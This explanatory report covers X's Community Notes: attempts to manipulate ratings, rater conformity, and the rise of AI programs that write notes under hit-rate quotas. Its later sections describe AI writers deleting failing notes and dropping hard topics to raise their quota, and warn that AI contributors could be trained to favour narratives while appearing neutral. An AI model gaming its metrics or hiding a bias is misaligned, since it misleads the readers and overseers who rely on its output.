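However, the simulated saboteurs rated notes more or less at random. An attacker who cares about one note needs only enough people to outweigh the honest raters on that note, so the percentages may greatly overstate the size of a practical attack. The data that Truong and colleagues used listed 1.15 million raters, and 12% of those would be about 138,000 people, a number an attacker would struggle to recruit. The average simulated note had only 92 ratings, 12% of which is about 11.

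### Evidence from the real site

Some people on X have openly tried to manipulate the votes. CJR's *Get Noted* (June 2025), by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, describes one case. An account called Shadow of Ezra had made a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, and a note correcting the claim became Helpful about three hours after someone proposed it. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as not helpful. About 24 hours later, the note lost its Helpful status, and X stopped showing it to the public.

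The researchers found at least twenty similar appeals from Shadow of Ezra and another channel. X had not replied to their request for comment when they published.

The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but notes can also lose their status when ordinary raters arrive later and disagree. Only registered contributors can rate notes, so most of the 160,000 subscribers may have been unable to help.

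In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) studied how many people an attack might need. They analyzed all 184 million ratings up to December 2025, from about 1.3 million raters. About 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings, which works out to an average of roughly 570 ratings each, compared with roughly 35 each for the other raters.

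The most active raters were more politically polarized than other raters, and they repeatedly rated notes on posts by the same authors. When the researchers removed some of these raters from the data and ran X's program again, different notes became visible. They concluded that a note's visibility often depends on a few dozen very active people.

This suggests that an attacker might need far fewer than 12% of all raters. A few dozen experienced accounts could affect some notes, especially if they had first built up a good record. The result is not evidence of cheating, though, since someone can rate thousands of notes sincerely. Part of the effect may also come from losing so many ratings, because a note with too few can't qualify.

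### Honest raters who follow the majority

The rules against manipulation may also change how honest people vote. In September 2022 the company began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final result. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that this gave people a reason to predict the result instead of giving their own opinion.

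Among 1,202 raters who were active both before and after 1 October 2022, the correlation between their ratings and how closely their viewpoints matched the notes' fell from 0.79 before that date to 0.53 afterwards. Among raters in general, the share on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the center. Controversial posts also received relatively fewer notes.

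The fall in correlation has other possible explanations. Elon Musk bought Twitter that same October, which may have changed who took part and what they argued about. The correlation would also have fallen if people had become fairer to notes from the other side, which would be good news. The researchers found that early users' viewpoints shifted more than those of people who joined after the change, but both groups were subject to the new rule, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

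If Alimohammadi and colleagues are right, the rule makes votes from the other side less informative, and bridging depends on those votes. Such a vote is valuable because the rater would normally disagree, but X learns much less from it if the rater is only guessing what everyone else will say. The damage resembles that of visible scores on a news site, except that here people would be following a result they predict rather than one they can see.

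The researchers propose weighting each rater's votes by how predictable their ratings are, given their usual leniency and viewpoint. If one person's ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 and another's by 0.5, the first person's vote would get 25 times as much weight. Someone who always disagreed with the majority could still keep their influence. In tests on real data, this method predicted new ratings better than X's program did.

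Better predictions don't necessarily make the system harder to manipulate. A saboteur who always rejects the same kind of note is also very predictable, so the system might give their votes a lot of weight.

### X's safeguards

Birdwatch's *Challenges*, part of the original guide, calls coordinated manipulation "a crucial risk for open rating systems" and predicts that people will attempt it. The entry requirements, the rater filter and the 48-hour limit all make an attack slower or more expensive. An attacker can't open a hundred accounts in one afternoon, because each needs its own phone number and six months of activity.

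Community Notes later announced a check that uses randomly chosen raters. X asks these contributors to rate particular notes, while other raters find a note on their own or follow a link to it. If a note is about to become Helpful but scores much lower among the randomly chosen raters, its support may have come from an organized group.

This is a sensible defense because a group can decide which notes to visit but not which ones X will assign to its members. But as announced, it applies to notes that are about to become Helpful, so it addresses groups that promote bad notes but not groups that bury good ones, as Shadow of Ezra tried to do. It also wouldn't help if bad raters made up 12% of all contributors, as in the simulation, because they would make up about 12% of the random sample too.

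X could extend the check to notes that are about to lose their Helpful status. A note would then stay up if random raters still liked it, even after a sudden wave of negative votes. This would take more ratings from people with no particular interest in the post, which may be hard to get.

Meta and TikTok now face the same problem because they have adopted the same core algorithm, according to Truong and colleagues. Neither company gives researchers access to its data or code. Meta's Oversight Board has advised the company not to introduce community notes in countries affected by crises or long conflicts, where governments or armed groups might manipulate the ratings. It also recommends initially excluding countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

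### Are the published notes accurate?

The evidence on accuracy is fairly good. Miller and colleagues report that a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found 97% of those it examined entirely accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues cite other research in which contributors and professional fact-checkers often agreed about posts.

The 97% figure covers only one subject, which has an unusually large amount of published research to cite. Notes about breaking news or disputed election claims may be much harder to get right. Contributors also rely partly on professional fact-checkers. About one note in twenty explicitly cites a fact-checking source, and the share is higher on sensitive topics.

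High accuracy is consistent with the high pollution rates in the simulations. Truong and colleagues counted a note as unhelpful if it was too one-sided or scored too low, and an accurate note can still be one-sided. For example, a correction may get every fact right but leave out something that readers on the other side consider important.

The larger problem seems to be the accurate notes that never appear. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 became Helpful. Many of the rest were probably poor, unnecessary or duplicates, so the low share doesn't mean that the filter wrongly rejected them all. A study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is more informative because it looked only at misleading posts that had an accurate note. X never showed the note on 74% of those posts.

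The center is a strong critic of X. According to CJR, Musk sued it over its reports in 2023, but a court dismissed the complaint. The center's sample also concerned the 2024 American election, where the two sides were especially unlikely to agree, so the figure is probably higher than it would be for posts about fake animal videos, for example.

More ratings alone wouldn't publish all of these notes. Miller and colleagues looked at human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or had already reached a decision. On average, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% were Not Helpful. The remaining four fifths had enough ratings to qualify, but raters had not agreed strongly enough either way.

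## Community Notes with AI writers, when ratings become the scarce resource

Since September 2025, X has let developers connect programs that write Community Notes. Only people can rate the notes, and X still uses bridging to choose which ones everyone sees. A program can write hundreds of notes a day, but each note needs about ten ratings from volunteers to have a chance of being shown to everyone.

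Volunteers were falling behind long before AI programs began writing notes. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* (2026) cites a study in which 87.7% of the notes proposed between January 2021 and January 2025 remained undecided. X therefore limits how many notes each program can write and raises the limit for programs whose notes do well.

### The entry test

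A new AI writer must pass a test on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see any of its work. Miller and colleagues describe three automatic checks:

- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a program that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model called ClaimOpinion scores how likely raters are to find each note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

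The ClaimOpinion check is lenient. If a program's notes scored exactly like past Helpful notes, 80% of them would score above the upper limit and 5% below the lower one. Of the 52 accounts that submitted 50 notes, only five failed. Of the 47 that passed, 32 published notes for volunteers to rate and 15 never did.

### Hit rates and quotas

After the test, an AI writer's daily limit depends mainly on its hit rate:

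hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all counted notes

Suppose 15 of a program's last 100 notes became Helpful, 3 became Not Helpful and 82 are undecided. Its hit rate is (15 − 3) / 100, or 12%. The limit rises faster at higher hit rates:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 12% | 110 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Undecided notes lower the hit rate. If the program had held back ten of its 82 undecided notes, its hit rate would have been 12 out of 90, or 13.3%, and its limit would have risen from 110 to 150. A developer therefore has good reason to make the program skip any post on which raters might not agree.

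X softens this a little. When it calculates the hit rate over the last 14 days, it leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so a program isn't penalized for writing about posts that few people saw. It also calculates the rate over the last 100 notes and uses whichever rate is higher. But repeated failures lower the limit quickly. A program can write only five notes a day if three of its last five decided notes were Not Helpful, and only two a day if eight of its last ten were.

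Most human note writers would do badly under these rules. Human-written notes with enough ratings become Helpful only slightly more often than Not Helpful, which gives an average hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record would usually get the normal minimum of five notes a day.

X also controls which posts AI writers receive. Its shortest list has about 430 posts a day, each of which several users have explicitly asked to have a note on. The longest has about 24,000, and a post can get on it through a single weaker sign, such as someone asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. Only programs with a good record get the longer lists. Posts on the shortest list are the most likely to get a Helpful note, but half of them are more than ten hours old when they appear on it.

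### How X's own writer saves ratings

X's parent company runs an AI writer of its own, the Community Writer, under the same quotas as everyone else's. Miller and colleagues, who work there, stopped changing it for 28 days in June 2026 and measured how it performed. It works in four stages:

1. **Predict.** A model estimates whether a post will ever get a Helpful note, using the post's text, its views and reposts, and its author's history.
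2. **Draft.** Two versions of Grok research the post and write up to three notes each. One of them had extra training on notes that people had found helpful. Either can decline to write.
3. **Filter.** Other models discard drafts that raters would probably reject, that repeat a recent mistake, or whose sources don't match the picture or video in the post.
4. **Delete.** Once volunteers start rating a note, a model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail. This can happen after only three ratings.

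On the longest list, these stages removed almost everything before a volunteer had to read it:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| On the list | 682,889 |
| Judged worth trying | 116,649 |
| Draft written | 76,787 |
| Note sent to raters | 8,981 |
| Note shown | 946 |

The prediction stage also discards posts that deserved a note. The longest list included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note became Helpful, but only 55.8% remained after prediction, so the model discarded about a quarter of those on the list. People could still write notes on the discarded posts, as they did here, but these figures don't count posts that deserved a note and never got one from a person.

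X's writer can't remove a failed note from the program's total by deleting it. But deletion may improve the writer's hit rate, if a deleted note counts as neither Helpful nor Not Helpful. In the earlier example, deleting the three Not Helpful notes in time would raise the hit rate from 12% to 15% and the limit from 110 to 200.

In June, X's AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed, while using 22% of all ratings. Per rating, it therefore produced almost four times as many shown notes as everyone else combined. It also did better than the best human contributors. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for X's designated top writers.

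### From a few bots to half of all visible notes

AI accounts wrote a small share of Community Notes at first. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight AI accounts that wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes X showed each day. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a think tank's study of the first seven months, counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. By May, according to the news site Indicator, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes.

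| Period | AI writers counted | Share of notes written | Share of notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (CJR) | 8 accounts | not given | 5–10% |
| September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street Institute) | 24 accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 (Indicator) | 8 accounts | not given | 50.3% |
| June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | X's writer alone | 41% | 52% |

X's writer submitted roughly 40,000 notes in those 28 days of June, about five times as many as all AI accounts together in February.

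Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X shows each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, and R Street found that people kept writing roughly as many notes as before through March.

The later figures suggest some replacement too. For every 100 notes X showed per day before AI writers arrived, it now shows 186. If X's writer still supplies 52% of them, everyone else supplies about 89, down from 100. This is a rough estimate because it combines a share from June with a total from September.

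In June, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had no human-written note. Miller and colleagues conclude that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Without the AI note, some of those people would presumably have written one, but other posts might have received no note.

### Are AI notes better than human ones?

R Street found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, found the opposite. They ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

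The choice of posts probably explains most of this conflict. In R Street's data, AI writers worked from X's lists of posts that users had already questioned, while people could write about any post. X also supplied Li and Bakker's posts, and human notes on those posts did twice as well as human notes in general. R Street's AI writers therefore seem to have benefited from working on posts where any decent note was more likely to succeed.

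R Street's human total also includes notes saying that a post was not misleading, which AI writers can't submit. These made up 17.6% of human notes. Even if X showed none of them, leaving them out would raise the share of human notes shown only from 8.9% to 10.8%.

Li and Bakker's AI writer had a different disadvantage. It started late because it received a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The typical human note received 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and Li and Bakker explain that X's formula tends to give lower scores to notes with few ratings.

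The gap almost disappears when the notes had similar exposure:

| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| All notes on all posts (R Street Institute) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Same posts (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Same posts, at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Same posts, at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Same posts, written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

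The last row is the fairest of these comparisons, but it covers only about 400 notes.

Li and Bakker also reran X's formula using only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that the same people judged the AI and human notes. AI notes scored an average of 0.21 and human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. People gave an AI note and a human note on the same post the same rating 71% of the time. When the ratings differed, people preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

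In one analysis, however, which used X's original scores and gave every post equal weight, the AI note beat the human note in only 46% of comparisons. Those scores still include the effect of arriving late, so they don't contradict the AI notes' advantage among shared raters, though they show how small it is.

Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all gave AI notes a higher share of "helpful" ratings than human notes, an advantage that matters for bridging. The difference was about 11 to 13 percentage points on the left and in the center, and about 6 on the right. Li and Bakker's AI notes were also much less likely to receive Not Helpful status (1.1% vs. 4.1%).

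X labels AI-written notes, so raters knew which notes were written by AI. This could have biased the results in either direction, since some raters may have rated those notes lower and others may have trusted them more.

Li and Bakker tested only one program, and quality varies a lot between developers. Two of the 24 AI accounts in R Street's study did clearly worse than the average human writer. Among notes that reached a verdict, 32% of one account's and 46% of the other's were Helpful, compared with 69% of human notes.

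The timing has since changed as well. With access to the longest list, X's writer now often proposes a note first. On posts where both it and someone else proposed a note, its note came first 60% of the time, not counting notes it deleted. A new comparison might therefore have to correct for human notes arriving late.

X's writer also had a lower success rate in June than the AI writers R Street studied, with X showing only about 9% of its notes compared with 18.0% of theirs. This doesn't necessarily mean that the notes had become worse, because the writer was working through longer lists of less obvious posts and many more notes were competing for ratings.

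### What a shown note costs in ratings

R Street divided the total ratings for AI notes and for human notes by the number of each that X showed, and got 304 ratings per shown AI note and 908 per shown human note. A single note needs far fewer ratings to qualify, but these figures are higher because they include ratings of notes that X never showed. If each rating takes a minute and a half, as R Street assumes, volunteers spent almost eight hours per shown AI note and almost 23 hours per shown human note.

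This threefold difference has two causes. X was twice as likely to show an AI note as a human one, and each AI note received about a third fewer ratings, an average of 55 compared with 81 for human notes. The higher success rate came largely from easier posts. AI notes may have received fewer ratings partly because they arrived late, which saves volunteers' time but also makes a good note less likely to appear.

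On Li and Bakker's posts, the same calculation gives about 455 ratings per shown AI note and 610 per shown human note. AI notes were still a more efficient use of volunteers' time, but by a much smaller margin. These AI notes came from one program without the deletion stage that X's writer uses, and deletion can save many more ratings.

AI writers waste ratings mainly by correcting things that don't need it. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, when raters found fault with an AI note, they said it was "not needed" 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes. The study's AI program sometimes treated jokes and opinions as factual claims. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from, under a post that was only a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on ratings that marked AI notes as unnecessary.

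Duplicate notes use up ratings too. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an account by the developer of one AI writer, describes a false rumor about the politician James Talarico. People and programs proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts that spread it. The developer's note got five ratings, and only about 2% of the notes had become Helpful when the developer checked. Giving a hundred notes ten ratings each takes a thousand ratings, even if most make the same correction.

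### Would the unjudged notes have passed?

In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes never got a verdict. Some had plenty of ratings but not enough agreement, while others had hardly any ratings. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings.

R Street identified 7,040 AI notes that seemed to lack only ratings. Among AI notes that had received a verdict, 88.8% were Helpful. R Street applied each AI writer's success rate to that writer's unjudged notes and projected that 6,193 of the 7,040 would become Helpful if enough people rated them. That would more than double the number of AI notes X had shown.

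This projection is probably far too high, though R Street calls it conservative. It assumes that the unjudged notes resemble those that received a verdict, and notes receive one only when raters agree. R Street reports that X's program had blocked about 15,500 other AI notes because their support came mostly from one political side. If those count as reviewed notes that failed, only 26% of reviewed AI notes succeeded, and the 7,040 would yield about 1,800 extra notes.

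Even 1,800 might be too high. Volunteers choose what to rate, and they may have skipped some of these notes because the notes looked pointless. Others were probably on posts that few people saw, where a note would do less good. X could easily test this by asking randomly chosen raters to judge a few hundred of the notes.

R Street suggests sending volunteers first to notes by writers with good records. X already does some of this by giving top writers priority in the notifications it sends to raters. This should lead to more notes being shown per rating, but it can also keep newcomers out, because they need ratings to build a record and raters would see their notes last. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June qualified as top writers.

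R Street also proposes AI raters that would do a first round of sorting. They would be clearly labelled and have less influence than people. X's writer already does something similar in private when it filters its own drafts, but letting programs cast votes that count would be a much bigger step. Developers would probably train AI raters on the same past ratings as AI writers, so both could make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weak evidence that a note is good.

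### Notes that people and a machine write together

In February 2026, X began testing collaborative notes. A top writer requests a note, Grok drafts it, and contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes. Grok then decides whether to write a new version. People might find it easier to improve a draft than to write a note from scratch, so this could have led more people to take part.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) covers all 19,146 note versions written up to 5 May, on 10,600 posts. The most common type of suggestion, making up about 40%, disputed a claim. Grok adopted 38% of suggestions that criticized sources and 31% of those that edited the wording, its highest rates, but only 1% of those that expressed a personal value judgment.

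Final versions of the notes scored significantly higher than first versions, and notes with more revisions improved more. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because X replaces badly rated versions more readily than well-rated ones. A version that scored badly partly through bad luck would tend to be followed by a higher score even if the new text were no better.

But X showed only 1.8% of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes from the same period. Too few people took part. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, about half the number it needed to become Helpful. The median was 12 raters for ordinary AI notes and 23 for human ones.

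Revising a note makes the shortage of ratings worse because each new version starts with none. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second, and 22% rated the fifth. De and colleagues suggest carrying over some of the information from old ratings to new versions. X could estimate how much to carry over by comparing the ratings of people who rated both.

X's rules also kept the group small. At launch, the test covered only posts in English, and only contributors with a record of successful notes could suggest changes, according to Semana's *Red social X implementa novedad con las notas colaborativas* (2026). De and colleagues found that the people who rated collaborative notes were mostly experienced and more politically polarized than other raters. Notes improved more after suggestions from the most active raters and less after suggestions from the most partisan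 ones, but this result rests on only 285 revisions.

Collaborative notes may still be worth having, because more than three quarters of the posts in the study had no other note. Those posts may have been harder to correct or less widely seen, which would also help explain why so few of the notes succeeded.

### Learning to write what raters like

X's AI writer uses past ratings at nearly every stage. Those ratings helped train the models that choose posts, write notes, discard drafts and delete failing notes. This is close to preference training, and it raises the same concern as ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that people may approve of something convincing but wrong.

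Bridging offers some protection, because a note that favors one political side will usually lose the other side's support. Raters can also open the sources. But bridging doesn't help when a false claim sounds equally reasonable to both sides.

There is little evidence on accuracy. Using outside ratings of websites, Li and Bakker found that the AI notes cited somewhat more credible sources than the human notes (an average of 1.66 versus 1.53 on a scale from 0 to 2). Those ratings covered only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links, and a reliable website may not support what a note claims. R Street, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all measure quality mainly by some form of approval. A more informative test would have fact-checkers judge a random sample of shown notes without knowing who wrote them.

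Raters do catch some errors. CJR describes an AI note that said an event during Donald Trump's second term happened after his presidency had ended. Volunteers voted against showing it. Another AI note wrongly claimed that a video of an October 2025 protest in Boston was from 2017. X never showed that note to the public either, but contributors can see unapproved notes. A screenshot of it spread widely, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

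*Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) reports that professional fact-checkers expected AI writers to produce more notes, faster, but worried about factual errors and wanted people to review the results. AI writers also depend on the work of professional fact-checkers, and often cite sources such as Reuters, Snopes and PolitiFact.

A more certain problem is that quotas reward AI writers for avoiding difficult subjects. The developer of the midterms bot began adding notes on health because election notes often failed. Notes on harmless topics, such as the causes of body odor, got plenty of approval.

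Suppose a program writes only about elections and has a hit rate of 3%. Its limit is about nine notes a day. If it adds an equal number of notes on easy subjects, with a hit rate of 25%, its overall rate rises to 14% and its limit to 170. Adding easy notes can therefore let the program write more notes on difficult subjects, but a developer who cares only about the limit would drop elections altogether. X could avoid this by comparing each note with others on the same subject.

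AI writers haven't solved the problem of contested claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reported in October 2026 that NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, had collected posts with false claims about the American midterm elections, and that X showed no note on 93.1% of them. NewsGuard chose a subject on which bridging works badly, and the figure doesn't show whether AI writers made things better or worse.

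AI writers may still do better than people on such subjects. R Street found that X showed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones. The AI writers again chose from posts that users had questioned, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

### When a few operators write most of the notes

Indicator described the eight accounts that dominated in May as "anonymous bots" and worried that power over fact-checking was moving to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. Some of those accounts probably belonged to X. X's own AI writer uses several accounts, and a month later it was supplying more than half of all visible notes.

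X's replies are reasonable but limited. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes on X shows that people value them. Miller and colleagues add that volunteers still decide which notes X shows, that the company's program gets no special access, and that its code is public. Outside developers can also run competing programs.

But volunteers can judge only the notes that someone has written. A program could write accurate, neutral notes about one party's false claims and ignore the other's. Even if every note deserved to pass, readers would get a distorted picture of who spreads falsehoods. According to The Decoder, Meta's Oversight Board warned that people could train AI contributors to favor certain narratives while appearing neutral. Outsiders could look for such bias in X's public data by comparing the posts each AI writer corrects with the posts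 it could have corrected, but they would need X's lists to do it well.

An honest operator can cause trouble too. If one program writes half of all visible notes, its blind spots affect far more posts than any one person's would. A fault in it could also remove half of the notes overnight.

More competition would help, but only 19 AI accounts remained active in 2026, and some belonged to the same operator. X limits each account to 500 notes a day, but an operator can exceed that by running several accounts. In June, X's writer submitted about 1,430 notes a day, which takes at least three accounts. A limit on each operator's total would spread the work more widely, although X would show fewer notes until other writers filled the gap.
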